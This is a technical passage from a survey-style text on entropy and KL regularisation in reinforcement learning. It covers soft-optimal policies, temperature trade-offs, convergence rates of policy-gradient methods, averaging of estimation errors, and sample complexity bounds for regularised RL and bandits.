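Long tasks need an even lower temperature. In the corridor with twenty trapdoors and γ = 0.95, the smallest gap is at the start, where the correct lever is worth 0.377 and the trapdoor nothing. With τ = 0.05 and a KL penalty towards the coin-flipping policy, the policy that solves the soft Bellman equation reaches the goal in only 19% of attempts, even though exp(−Δ/τ) is about 0.0005, which suggests a negligible loss. Choosing the correct lever with certainty incurs a penalty of τ log 2, about 0.035, in every cell. Discounted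 over the whole corridor, these penalties total 0.445, more than the goal is worth from the start. The agent therefore chooses almost at random in cell 0, where it pulls the correct lever 58% of the time, and favours the correct lever strongly only nearer the goal.

At τ = 0.01 the total penalty is 0.089, and the agent fails less than once in a trillion attempts. A designer choosing a temperature should therefore compare τD(π*) with the reward at stake, as well as τ with Δ. Müller and Cayci's upper bound helps little in such cases because D(π*) appears in it as an exponent. With four actions, γ = 0.99, a uniform reference and a gap of 0.1, D(π*) can be 139, and the expression above stays over 1 until τ is below about 1/13,000. At that temperature, the linear bound already guarantees a loss of about 0.01 or less.

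### Which optimal policy remains at zero temperature

When several policies are optimal for the task reward, lowering τ towards zero selects the one with the smallest D, which is the one closest to the reference along its own trajectories. All these policies have the same J, so among them J − τD is largest for that policy at every temperature. Müller and Cayci prove that the soft-optimal policy converges to it.

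*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with a uniform reference, the limiting policy need not choose equally among all the optimal actions in each state. In a task with three states, the paper's soft-optimal policy settled on one of two equally good actions.

Suppose two levers lead to two rooms of equal value before regularisation, where the agent stays for ever. In the left room both actions are always optimal, while in the right room only one is. Acting optimally in the right room therefore earns τ log 2 less regularised reward per step. At γ = 0.9, this makes the right lever worth about 6.24τ less than the left one. The policy formula divides this difference by τ, so the result is about 6.24 however low the temperature is. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of pulling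 the left lever approaches 512/513.

Jhaveri and colleagues propose computing Q-values at a temperature σ but choosing actions at a higher temperature τ, for example with σ = τ². The right lever is then worth 6.24τ² less, and dividing by τ leaves 6.24τ, which vanishes as τ goes to zero. They prove that if σ/τ goes to zero, the policy converges to the reference policy restricted to the optimal actions. If the reference is uniform, the limiting policy chooses evenly among them.

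These limits are optimal only if the reference policy gives the optimal actions nonzero probability. In an example from Jhaveri and colleagues, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of 1 for exactly ½ and 0 otherwise. A uniform reference policy picks ½ with probability zero, so every policy with a finite KL penalty does too and has an expected reward of 0. Lowering τ does not change this.

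### When an entropy bonus rewards delay

With |A| actions, a policy's KL divergence from the uniform policy equals log|A| minus its entropy. An entropy bonus with coefficient τ is therefore the same as a KL penalty towards the uniform policy with the same coefficient, plus a constant reward of τ log|A| per step. If all episodes have the same length, or never end, the constant adds the same total to every policy's return, so the two regularisers have the same soft-optimal policy. If the agent can end an episode early, the constant rewards it for continuing, so the soft-optimal policies can differ.

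Suppose one action ends the episode for a reward of 1, and four others keep the agent where it is for no reward. Let γ be 0.99 and τ be 0.01. The policy that maximises task reward leaves immediately. But an agent that stays and chooses evenly among the four staying actions earns an entropy bonus of 0.01 × log 4, or about 0.0139, per step. Discounted over an infinite episode, this adds up to about 1.386, more than the reward for leaving. The soft-optimal agent therefore leaves with a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁷ per step and earns almost no task reward.

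With a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, the agent gains nothing by staying. Choosing evenly among all five actions has no penalty, while avoiding the exit is penalised by 0.01 × log(5/4) per step. The soft-optimal agent leaves with probability 70% at each step and earns 0.996 in discounted task reward. The linear bound limits a KL-penalised agent's loss to τ log 5, about 0.016, because the optimal policy makes only one choice before the episode ends. The general bound for the entropy bonus is 1.61, which is too large to rule out any possible loss.

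Lowering the temperature solves the problem, but a longer horizon requires a lower temperature. Staying forever is worth more than leaving whenever τ log 4 > 1−γ, which means above τ = 0.0072 at γ = 0.99 and above τ = 0.00072 at γ = 0.999.

The entropy bonus helps in other tasks, such as the trapdoor corridor, where a mistake ends the attempt and the reward for continuing therefore favours the correct levers. At τ = 0.05, an agent with an entropy bonus reaches the goal in over 99.8% of attempts, compared with 19% under the KL penalty. Neither regulariser is safer in general. An entropy bonus favours long attempts, and a KL penalty discourages attempts that require many deliberate choices.

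Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, found the same effect, which they call reward inflation, in soft actor-critic (SAC), which includes an entropy bonus. They tested it on a chain of five positions, with a reward of −0.05 per step until the agent reached the far end. Actions were numbers between −1 and 1, and only those of at least 0.8 moved the agent forward. With τ fixed at 0.2, acting randomly earned a bonus of about 0.14 per step, which raised the total reward per step to about 0.09, and SAC hardly ever reached the end. When SAC could adjust τ itself, it learned the task, but more slowly than versions without the inflation. In a variant where reaching the end did not stop the episode, all the versions found the best policy, as the theory predicts.

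A simulated two-legged robot showed the same fault. It was supposed to walk forwards, and falling ended the attempt. About a fifth of the way through training, it started holding the splits, which prolonged the attempt and earned more entropy bonuses. The bonus had become very small by the time Yu and colleagues examined the robot, but the robot took a long time to unlearn the behaviour.

They tried two remedies. One subtracts the running average of the entropy bonus, so that an ordinary step earns a bonus of about zero. The other removes the bonus from the value estimates and keeps it only in the policy update, so the agent still randomises its actions but its value estimates no longer count future randomness as reward. Over nine runs per method on two walking tasks, removing the bonus consistently gave top results. Subtracting the average also worked well on the easier task but did worse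 on the harder one. Without the bonus in its value estimates, the agent no longer maximises the regularised objective, so the bounds on the soft-optimal policy do not apply to it.

When actions are continuous, as in these tasks, entropy can also be negative. The bonus then becomes a penalty on every step, which gives the agent an incentive to end the episode too soon.

The entropy bonus of τ log|A| also distorts choices between states with different numbers of actions. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single action that gives a reward of 1, and another leads to a room with 1,000 actions that give no reward. At τ = 0.2, the entropy bonus in the second room is 1.38, so the agent chooses that door 87% of the time. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that inserting states of this general kind can make the soft-optimal policy as bad as the worst policy in the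 original task, without changing the truly optimal policy.

A KL penalty towards the uniform policy removes the reward for having many actions, and the agent then chooses the door to the useful room 99% of the time. But the penalty makes the agent undervalue rooms where good actions are rare. If only one of 1,000 actions in the useful room were worth 1 and the rest were worth 0, the room's regularised value would fall to 0.03.

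## Why regularised policy optimisation can converge faster

The soft-optimal policy usually earns less task reward than the best policy. Designers usually accept this loss for the sake of exploration, because a policy that stays random keeps trying different actions. But regularisation may also make the optimisation itself easier, even for a learner that already knows every transition and reward. An entropy bonus might smooth the objective so that a gradient method does not get stuck, or make the objective curve more sharply around its peak so that the method converges faster. A KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy might also average out errors in the value estimates.

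### A smoother objective

In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of entropy apart from sampling noise by computing the policy gradient exactly on a 5-by-5 grid with known transition probabilities. The agent starts in one corner. Always going right leads to a small reward, and always going down leads to a larger one. Even with exact gradients, about 25% of random starting policies ended at the smaller reward. When they added an entropy bonus and reduced it during training, none did.

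They then examined the objective around the worse solution. For each random direction, they took a small step forwards and an equal step backwards, and recorded each change in the objective. The difference between the two changes gives the slope in that direction, and their sum gives the curvature. Around the worse solution, the objective was almost flat and curved slightly downwards in the directions they tried, and a valley of poor policies separated the two solutions. With an entropy bonus, the objective increased in many directions. When they mixed in some random actions as well, the objective changed smoothly along the straight line from the worse solution to the better one, and in some cases it rose all the way.

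The flat regions come from the way these policies turn parameters into probabilities. A softmax policy has a parameter θ(s, a) for each action in each state and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(θ(s, a)). For a single choice between actions with rewards r(a), the gradient of the expected reward with respect to θ(a) is

π(a) · [ r(a) − average reward under π ]

An action that the policy takes once in a million attempts therefore has almost no gradient, however good it is.

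Ahmed and colleagues also trained policies for three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. The policies drew each action from a normal distribution, and instead of adding an entropy bonus, the researchers fixed its standard deviation σ. They evaluated the final policies with σ = 0. In Hopper and Walker, policies trained with σ above 0.1 learned faster than those trained with σ = 0.1, and their average final reward was two to eight times as high. The best learning rate was ten times larger at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.1. In Hopper, the curvature along the direction of improvement also fluctuated much less when σ was large. This would explain the larger learning rate, since a constant rate must be small enough for the highest curvature encountered during training.

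In HalfCheetah, more random policies learned a little faster, but every σ led to a similar final reward. Curvature fluctuations barely changed with σ, and the objective around the final solutions looked much the same. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the effect of entropy depends heavily on the environment. Their robot experiments used only five runs per setting. They also estimated gradients from samples, so better exploration may account for some of the gains in Hopper and Walker. The grid is a cleaner test, but it is very small.

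### Convergence with exact gradients

An entropy bonus can also speed up learning when the gradient is exact. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) first analyses a single choice between K actions with rewards between 0 and 1. Without entropy, if the policy starts uniform and the learning rate is 0.4, the loss after t updates is at most 5K²/t. The loss also eventually stays above Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best action, so the 1/t rate is tight. With an entropy bonus, the gap to the best regularised value shrinks exponentially.

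Without entropy regularisation, the best policy always picks the same action, and a softmax policy can only approach this as its parameters go to infinity. The objective levels off on the way, and the gradient shrinks in proportion to the remaining loss, so each halving of the loss takes about twice as many updates as the one before. With entropy regularisation, the objective peaks at finite parameters and is roughly parabolic near the peak. The loss there grows with the square of the distance from the peak and the gradient grows with the distance, so the gradient is proportional to the square root of the loss. When the loss is 0.0001, for example, its square root is 0.01, which is a hundred times larger than the loss.

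Both rates carry over to tasks with many states, provided every state has some chance of being the starting state. They also contain constants that depend on the smallest probabilities the policy assigns during training, and these constants can matter more than the rates. Mei and colleagues give an example without entropy regularisation in which three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The learner was close to the best policy after 100 updates when the actions' starting probabilities were 5%, 1% and 94%. When they were 1%, 5% and 94%, it first drifted towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to escape.

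Entropy does not remove this dependence. In the regularised problem, the distance to the solution is only guaranteed to shrink by a factor of

1 − ητ · (smallest action probability)

per update, where η is the learning rate. At low temperatures the solution itself gives poor actions tiny probabilities. For two levers worth 1 and 0 and η = 0.4, the distance shrinks by about 4% per update near the solution at τ = 0.5, but by only about 0.0004% at τ = 0.1. Convergence is exponential in both cases.

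Long tasks can be far worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a task with at most three actions per state in which the plain gradient method, without entropy, needs at least on the order of

(1/η) · |S|^(2^(c/(1−γ)))

updates to bring the average loss down to 0.07, where |S| is the number of states and c is a fixed constant. The learner has exact gradients, begins with a uniform policy and is equally likely to start in any state. The delay builds up along a chain of states, because each state needs at least roughly the time of the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If one state needs 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places further on need about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

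This result suggests that plain gradient methods need some modification, and regularisation is one candidate. But Mei and colleagues' exponential rate does not show that entropy regularisation is enough, because existing theory does not rule out an exponentially bad constant in that rate too (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020, *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*).

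### Natural gradients

The plain gradient measures the size of a step by how far the parameters move. The natural policy gradient measures it by how much the action probabilities change. To do this, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly each change in the parameters alters the policy. Two widely used algorithms, PPO and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), build on the same idea. For a softmax policy stored in a table, the natural gradient step without entropy is

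πₜ₊₁(a|s) ∝ πₜ(a|s) · exp( ηQₜ(s, a)/(1−γ) )

where ∝ means "proportional to" and Qₜ is the Q-function of the current policy. The update multiplies the probabilities of two equally good actions by the same factor, even if the policy almost never takes one of them. A rare but good action therefore no longer has a vanishing gradient.

With an entropy bonus, the step becomes

πₜ₊₁(a|s) ∝ πₜ(a|s)^(1−ητ/(1−γ)) · exp( ηQₜ(s, a)/(1−γ) )

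where Qₜ now includes future entropy bonuses. The exponent below 1 pulls the policy back towards uniform. Cen and colleagues prove that the error in the Q-function shrinks in proportion to (1−ητ)ᵗ for any learning rate up to (1−γ)/τ. The number of updates needed hardly depends on the number of states, and the rate does not involve the smallest action probability. Agarwal and colleagues had earlier proved a rate of order 1/t for natural gradients without entropy.

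At the largest allowed learning rate, the error shrinks by a factor γ per update at any temperature, and convergence is faster still once the policy is close enough to the solution. Policy iteration, a classical method without entropy, evaluates the current policy exactly and then switches to the highest-valued action in every state. It has the same guarantee of a factor γ per round, so this guarantee is no reason to prefer the regularised method when values are exact and steps are large.

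Li and colleagues' hard task does not need entropy regularisation to be solved quickly either. Agarwal and colleagues' bound for unregularised natural gradients grows only with the square of the horizon and does not depend on the number of states, so switching to natural gradients is enough to avoid the explosion in the number of iterations.

### Faster towards a different policy

The exponential rates of Mei and colleagues and of Cen and colleagues describe how quickly a learner approaches the soft-optimal policy, but the designer cares about the task reward. The table shows how many updates a learner needs in the two-lever example before it picks the better lever 99% or 99.9% of the time. The learner starts by picking each lever with equal probability, with η = 0.4 and, when entropy regularisation is used, τ = 0.1.

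| Method | Updates to reach 99% | Updates to reach 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | about 130 | about 1,260 |
| Plain gradient with entropy | about 210 | about 3,200 |
| Natural gradient | 12 | 18 |
| Natural gradient with entropy | 16 | 29 |

The entropy bonus slows both methods here because it is highest at the even split and pulls the policy back as soon as it moves away. But it can help a learner that starts with a bad policy. If the better lever starts with a probability of 0.0045%, the plain gradient takes about 27,600 updates to reach an even split without the bonus and about 14,600 with it. The natural gradient takes 25 updates without the bonus and 17 with it.

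A designer who wants a policy within ε of the best on the task reward must also lower the temperature as ε shrinks. Cen and colleagues use

τ = (1−γ)ε / (4 log|A|)

where |A| is the number of actions. At a fixed learning rate, their bound on the number of updates then grows in proportion to (1/ε) log(1/ε). This is no better than the bound of Agarwal and colleagues without entropy, which grows as 1/ε. To keep the number of updates proportional to log(1/ε), the designer has to raise the learning rate as the temperature falls.

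Mei and colleagues consider switching the entropy bonus off partway through training. At any temperature, the soft-optimal policy for a single choice gives the best action the highest probability, so it is a good starting point for the plain gradient. However, their bound on the length of the entropy phase is proportional to e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1, and the final phase still converges at the rate 1/t. They also tried lowering the temperature in proportion to 1/log t, but their proof fails in that case because the smallest action probability approaches zero as the policy improves. They leave the general problem open.

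Müller and Cayci show that natural policy gradient without entropy regularisation eventually converges exponentially too. After k updates the loss is about exp(−Δηk), up to factors that are powers of k, where Δ is now the smallest gap in any state between the best action and a non-optimal one. They also prove a matching lower bound.

Their analysis rests on a close connection between the two methods. With infinitely small steps, following the unregularised natural gradient for time t gives exactly the soft-optimal policy at temperature 1/t, with the starting policy as the reference. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as adding a KL penalty. In the two-lever example, the match is exact even with steps of ordinary size. Starting from the even split, 25 unregularised updates with η = 0.4 produce the soft-optimal policy for τ = 0.1.

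When the learner does use entropy, its total error has two parts. Optimisation leaves an error of about exp(−τηk), and the soft-optimal policy itself loses about exp(−Δ/τ) in task reward. A higher temperature reduces the optimisation error and increases the loss from regularisation. The two exponents are equal at τ = √(Δ/(ηk)), which gives a total error of about

exp( −√(Δηk) )

The exponent grows with the square root of the number of updates, k. This rate is much faster than the earlier bound of order (log k)/(ηk), but still slower than the unregularised rate. When Δηk is 100, the regularised expression is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, and the unregularised one is e⁻¹⁰⁰. Both omit powers of k, which can dominate early in training, but faster eventual convergence is still not a good reason to add entropy to an exact natural gradient method.

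### When regularised methods may not converge

Practical algorithms simplify the regularised objective, and some simplifications may remove the guarantee of convergence. Neu and colleagues examined two well-known examples, one of which is TRPO. TRPO maximises the advantages of the current policy and limits the KL divergence from that policy. Its exact update has the same form as the natural gradient step without entropy. Neu and colleagues noticed that this update is identical to an older algorithm with a known guarantee, so exact TRPO converges to the optimal policy. The original TRPO paper had shown only that the policies keep improving, so they could still have levelled off at a poor one.

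A3C, which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2016, adds an entropy bonus to a policy-gradient method. It calculates advantages from the task reward alone and ignores how a change of policy affects future entropy. Solving its objective exactly at each round would give

πₖ₊₁(a|s) ∝ exp( ηₖAₖ(s, a) )

where Aₖ is the advantage under πₖ and ηₖ is the inverse of the temperature. Unlike in TRPO, the previous policy does not appear as a factor to hold the new one near it. The objective also changes with each new policy, so progress on one round's objective may be lost on the next. Neu and colleagues believe for these reasons that A3C does not converge in general, though they do not prove it. They recommend following the gradient of the full regularised objective instead.

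In the paper's own experiment, the missing guarantee made little difference. An agent had to learn the transition probabilities of a small grid with rewards of 5, 50 and 200, the largest furthest away. Over 20 runs per setting, the version based on A3C's objective performed about as well as the version with a guarantee, and both did slightly better than TRPO. Regularisation strength mattered more. When it was very strong, no method reached even the reward of 50, and when it was very weak, all of them learned to collect the 50 instead of the 200. A method with a fixed temperature and a fixed uniform reference did not find the best policy at any setting.

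### Beyond tables

Most of these convergence results assume a separate parameter for each state-action pair. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) covers policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, up to a constant in each state. With entropy regularisation, the natural policy gradient method converges exponentially until it reaches an error determined by how well the features can represent the values. This requires conditions on the features and on how well the visited states cover the task. Under weaker conditions, the paper proves a rate of about 1/T after T updates.

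Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) prove in *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* that plain policy gradient converges exponentially with continuous states and actions. They assume infinitely small steps and features that can represent the regularised Q-function exactly, up to a term that depends only on the state. They also show that the constants in their inequalities stay above a fixed positive bound throughout training, as Mei and colleagues needed to do in the tabular case. Neither result covers neural networks, because they learn their features during training.

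### Averaging out errors

Deep reinforcement learning uses estimated Q-values, which can be badly wrong. Cen and colleagues show that if every estimate is within δ of the true value, the regularised natural gradient converges at the usual rate until it reaches an error proportional to δ. Their bound allows for the worst possible error at every update. In practice, an estimate may be too high at one update and too low at the next, and a KL penalty towards the previous policy lets such errors cancel.

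Let qₖ be the estimated Q-function at round k, τ the strength of the entropy bonus and κ the strength of a KL penalty towards πₖ, the policy from the previous round. The new policy maximises the sum of the estimated value and the entropy bonus, minus the penalty. The solution is

πₖ₊₁ ∝ πₖ^β · exp( qₖ/(κ+τ) ), with β = κ/(κ+τ)

This is the regularised natural gradient step again, with η/(1−γ) equal to 1/(κ+τ), so a small learning rate and a strong KL penalty are the same thing. Starting from a uniform policy and substituting each round into the next gives

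πₖ₊₁ ∝ exp( (1−β)[ qₖ + βqₖ₋₁ + β²qₖ₋₂ + … ] / τ )

The numerator is a weighted average of all the Q-estimates so far. Without the KL penalty, β is zero and only the latest estimate counts. With the penalty and no entropy bonus, the policy depends on the plain sum of all past estimates.

Suppose two actions are truly worth 1.0 and 0.9, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The latest estimates rank the actions wrongly about 36% of the time. Averaging with β = 0.95 reduces the standard deviation to 16% of its original size, so the ranking is wrong 1.4% of the time. If the learner makes the same error in every round, averaging does not help.

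Vieillard and colleagues (2020) proved that KL penalties have this averaging effect in value iteration, which applies one Bellman update per round. Their proof required the penalty in the value estimates as well as in the policy update. *StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025) proved the effect for a penalty in the policy update alone, and extended the result to policy iteration.

Let εₖ be the error in round k, and let ‖ε‖ be the largest error over all states and actions. After many rounds of value iteration without a KL penalty, their bound on the distance from the soft-optimal solution settles at

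‖εₖ‖ + γ‖εₖ₋₁‖ + γ²‖εₖ₋₂‖ + …

With the penalty, averages replace the individual errors:

‖Eₖ‖ + γ‖Eₖ₋₁‖ + γ²‖Eₖ₋₂‖ + …, where Eₖ = (1−β)[ εₖ + βεₖ₋₁ + β²εₖ₋₂ + … ]

The bound without the penalty adds up the sizes of the errors, so positive and negative errors cannot cancel. With γ = 0.99 and errors of size 0.1, this bound is 10. If the errors are independent and β = 0.95, the bound with the penalty is about 1.6.

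The bounds are too loose to predict performance. Converting them into bounds on the loss in value multiplies them by 2/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, a bound of 1.6 becomes 320, but the discounted return cannot exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Averaging also slows learning, because the policy still depends on estimates made early on, when the policy was poor. When β exceeds γ, this effect shrinks in proportion to βᵏ, where k is the number of rounds. At β = 0.999, it takes about 690 rounds to halve. Davey and colleagues note that earlier researchers who analysed the worst possible error found only this slowdown, and so concluded that it was best to use no KL penalty.

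### Testing whether errors cancel

The average is hard to compute exactly with neural networks, since adding two networks' parameters does not generally add their outputs. Most algorithms therefore train a separate network to approximate the new policy, which introduces further errors. StaQ stores the last M Q-networks and computes the policy directly from their weighted outputs. With M = 1 there is no KL penalty. Davey and colleagues prove that if M is large enough and the estimates are exact, StaQ still converges to the soft-optimal policy.

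In tests on five simplified Atari games, with 20 runs per game, StaQ's overall performance rose almost steadily with M, the number of networks it stored. From M = 300, it was virtually the same as when StaQ kept every network. With M = 1, performance sometimes collapsed during training. In one game, storing 300 networks increased the running time only from 9.6 to 10.5 hours. Methods that approximated the same KL-penalised update with a separate policy network had results between those of StaQ with M = 1 and M = 50.

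These results show that the KL penalty helped, but they don't show that it helped by cancelling errors. A larger M also makes the policy change more slowly, which could stabilise training in other ways. There was good reason to doubt that the errors would cancel. Each round usually starts from the previous round's network and reuses much of its data, so successive errors are likely to be similar.

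Davey and colleagues therefore measured the errors in two small control tasks, Pendulum and Mountain Car. They used versions with a finite number of states so that they could calculate the true Q-function. A neural network estimated the Q-values, and the policy update was exact. In each round, they compared the largest error in the weighted average of recent estimates with the largest error in the latest estimate. Over 50 runs, the average became more accurate than the latest estimate as training went on.

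So some of the errors did cancel, even though the rounds shared a network. With the strengths used in the test, κ = 1 and τ = 0.03, fully independent errors would have shrunk to about 12% of their original size. The test did not measure how much the cancellation improved the policy, and its tasks were much simpler than the games in which a larger M raised the scores.

Averaging cannot help an agent that never finds a reward. In standard Mountain Car, StaQ with M = 300 scored −199, while DQN scored −105. StaQ starts with a nearly uniform policy, and Davey and colleagues found that a uniform policy never reached the goal in five million steps. With no reward to distinguish the actions, the entropy bonus kept StaQ's policy close to uniform. StaQ solved the task once the agent repeated each chosen action for several steps, which gave it a chance of escaping the valley.

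## How many samples a regularised problem needs

Averaging makes better use of noisy estimates, but the amount of noise depends on how much data the learner has. To work out how much data it needs, theorists often assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. The learner can then sample any state without first reaching it, which removes the problem of exploration and leaves only that of estimating the transition probabilities.

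Let K be the number of state–action pairs, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no policy's value exceeds the horizon H = 1/(1−γ). Without regularisation, a learner needs about KH³/ε² samples to find a policy within ε of the best, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. With K = 1,000, H = 100 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10¹¹ samples.

The factor H³ comes from the way errors add up over H steps. The variances of the individual steps sum to the variance of the whole return, which is at most of order H², so a typical step has a variance of about H. With N samples per pair, the error in the estimated value of the next state is then typically about √(H/N). Over H steps the total error is about √(H³/N), so the number of samples needed grows as H³. A looser argument uses only the fact that the value lies between 0 and H. It allows an error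 of about H/√N at every step and H²/√N in total, so the number of samples would grow as H⁴.

### Regularisation as a tool for the original task

Kozuno, Yang and colleagues showed in *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2022) that a regularised algorithm can reach this limit. They analysed value iteration with an entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards the previous policy, and let the strengths of both shrink to zero in a fixed ratio. The regulariser then vanishes from the objective, but the algorithm still averages past Q-estimates. One version runs for about H rounds and draws H²/ε² samples per state-action pair in each, which in the example means about 100 rounds of a million samples per pair.

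Plain Q-learning needs H times as many samples to estimate Q* to the same accuracy. The guarantee of Kozuno and colleagues holds only for ε up to 1/√H if the agent switches to an older policy at each successive step, and up to 1/H if it uses only the final policy. In the example, these limits are 0.1 and 0.01. With the KL penalty alone, the limit would be 1/H².

This method cannot improve on the lower bound of KH³/ε² samples, because its final policy must still do well on the task reward and the bound applies to every algorithm for that problem.

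### A faster rate for a different objective

The lower bound no longer applies if the designer judges the policy on the regularised objective, with a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy. In *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Liu proves that about

KH³ / ( ε · max(ε, τ) )

samples then suffice, plus a usually much smaller number of order KH. The method draws the same number of samples for every pair, estimates the transition probabilities and computes the soft-optimal policy for the estimated task. As long as ε is at most of the order of both H and H²/τ, no algorithm can manage with fewer, even if it chooses each sample in the light of the earlier ones.

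At τ = 1, the example needs 10¹⁰ samples instead of 10¹¹. Regularisation reduces the number of samples by a factor of τ/ε, so it helps only when the target accuracy ε is smaller than the temperature τ. The best earlier bound of this kind was KH⁵/(τε), which gives 10¹⁴ samples here and improves on the unregularised rate only when ε is below τ/H², which is 0.0001 in this example.

### Why small errors cost so little

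Suppose two levers have values that differ by Δ, the reference policy is uniform, and the learner's estimates are wrong by just enough to swap the two values. Without regularisation, the learner pulls the worse lever and loses Δ. With regularisation, it merely prefers the worse lever as strongly as it should have preferred the better one. Its loss on the regularised objective is

Δ · tanh( Δ/(2τ) )

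which is about Δ²/(2τ) when Δ is well below τ, and about Δ when it is well above. At τ = 1, swapping values 0.1 apart costs 0.005, and swapping values 0.01 apart costs only 0.00005. At τ = 0.01, swapping values 0.1 apart costs almost the full 0.1, because the policy is nearly deterministic and the mistake reverses it.

The same holds for any number of actions. When the Q-errors are small compared with the temperature τ, the loss in a state is about the variance of the errors across actions divided by 2τ.

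With N samples per state-action pair, the Q-error is at most about √(H³/N), with or without a regulariser. An unregularised learner's loss can be proportional to this error, but a regularised learner's loss shrinks with the square of the error, as H³/(τN), once the error is below τ. In the example, the error falls below τ at about a million samples per pair.

### Why the horizon still enters as H³

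The squared Q-error limits the loss in a single state, and the agent passes through about H states. Adding up the worst cases would give a loss of H⁴/(τN) and require 10¹² samples in the example, more than without regularisation. Liu removes the extra factor of H by using the connection between errors in successive states. The Q-error for an action comes from the one-step errors the agent will meet after taking it, so its variance across actions measures how much the choice of action affects their total. The effects of successive choices are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. Their sum over a whole trajectory is at most about H³/N, the same order as the largest squared error in one state.

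The remaining H³ is unavoidable in tasks where the agent keeps returning to the same uncertain transition. In the task used to prove the lower bound, two levers lead to two rooms. Each room gives a reward of 1 per step until the agent leaves, which happens with a small probability at every step (about 0.34% at H = 100). After a million samples, the learner's estimate of this probability is typically off by only 0.00006. That error still shifts the room's estimated value by about 0.3, because it counts again at every step the agent stays.

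If the agent can meet each uncertain transition only once per attempt, H² replaces H³ in the limit of many samples. Liu checked this by replacing each room with a long chain of separate states. The calculated loss for a given number of samples per pair then grew as H^2.06, compared with H^3.07 for the original rooms. Redesigning a task this way would not save samples overall, because the chains multiply the number of pairs by more than H.

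Simulations of the two rooms at H = 40 showed both regimes. The worst loss fell as N^−0.53 when samples were few and as N^−1.01 when they were plentiful. In the fast regime, this loss grew as H^3.02 between H = 20 and H = 320.

In the simulations, the bound also greatly overestimated the number of samples needed. The theorem multiplies H³/(τN) by a constant of nearly 190,000, but the measured loss was about 0.025 times H³/(τN). In a random task with 30 states, the loss was less than a hundred-thousandth of H³/(τN). The figures of 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ are therefore useful for comparing the two objectives, but not for planning an experiment.

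Sampling every pair equally often is also wasteful. The most useful samples come from noisy transitions that the optimal policy often revisits. Concentrating samples on these transitions cut the loss by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 in three test tasks. A real learner would first have to estimate which ones they are.

These rates apply to the soft-optimal policy, not to the rule that weights each attempt by exp(return/τ), which treats chance outcomes as if the agent could choose them. Liu tested both rules on a task with a rare jackpot. With H = 40 and τ = 2, the chance of the jackpot is about 1 in 22,000, yet it dominates the exponential weights. Learning those weights takes on the order of 22,000 samples per pair, while eight samples per pair are enough to bring the average error in the soft-optimal probabilities below 0.1.

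### Bandits, where most of the answers are known

In a bandit problem, the agent makes a single choice, receives a reward and starts again. In a contextual bandit, it sees some information, called the context, before choosing. Theorists often model the training of language models this way, with the prompt as the context and the complete response as the action.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues found the faster rate for contextual bandits in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024). They proved that the number of samples must grow at least as fast as the smaller of 1/(τε) and 1/ε², and that 1/(τε) is achievable when ε is small and the reference policy covers the possible responses well. The result also holds when people compare two responses instead of scoring them.

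*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a follow-up by the same first two authors, removed the coverage condition for a learner that explores. The algorithm adds a bonus to each estimated reward and plays the soft-optimal policy for these increased estimates. In each round, an ordinary bandit algorithm can lose up to an amount proportional to the bonus, so its regret over T rounds grows as √T, like that of UCBVI. With regularisation, the loss is proportional to the square of the bonus divided by τ. The squared bonuses shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so their sum, and therefore the regret, grows only as about log T.

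In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), Ji, Zhao and colleagues determined the regret almost exactly for a bandit with A actions and no context. The regret is about A/τ, times one or two factors of log T, when τ is above √(A/T), and about √(AT) when τ is below it. With ten actions and a million rounds, this threshold is τ ≈ 0.003. In simulations with four actions, regret grew as √T without regularisation, while the regularised curves gradually flattened, especially at high temperatures.

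The same pattern appears when the learner has only a fixed set of n recorded choices, made by the reference policy. Ji, Di and colleagues prove in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) that the best achievable loss is about SAC/(τn) under strong regularisation and √(SAC/n) under weak regularisation. Here S is the number of contexts, and C is the largest ratio of an action's probability under the soft-optimal policy to its probability under the reference policy. Their algorithm uses pessimistic estimates for actions that seldom appear in the data.

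### Longer tasks without a simulator

Much less is settled for tasks with many steps when the learner cannot sample freely. Zhao and colleagues (2025) also prove logarithmic regret for these tasks, but with extra factors of H that they leave as an open problem. They cite work by Tiapkin and colleagues in which a learner that explores only to find a good final policy needs about H⁵S²A/(τε) samples, where S is now the number of states.

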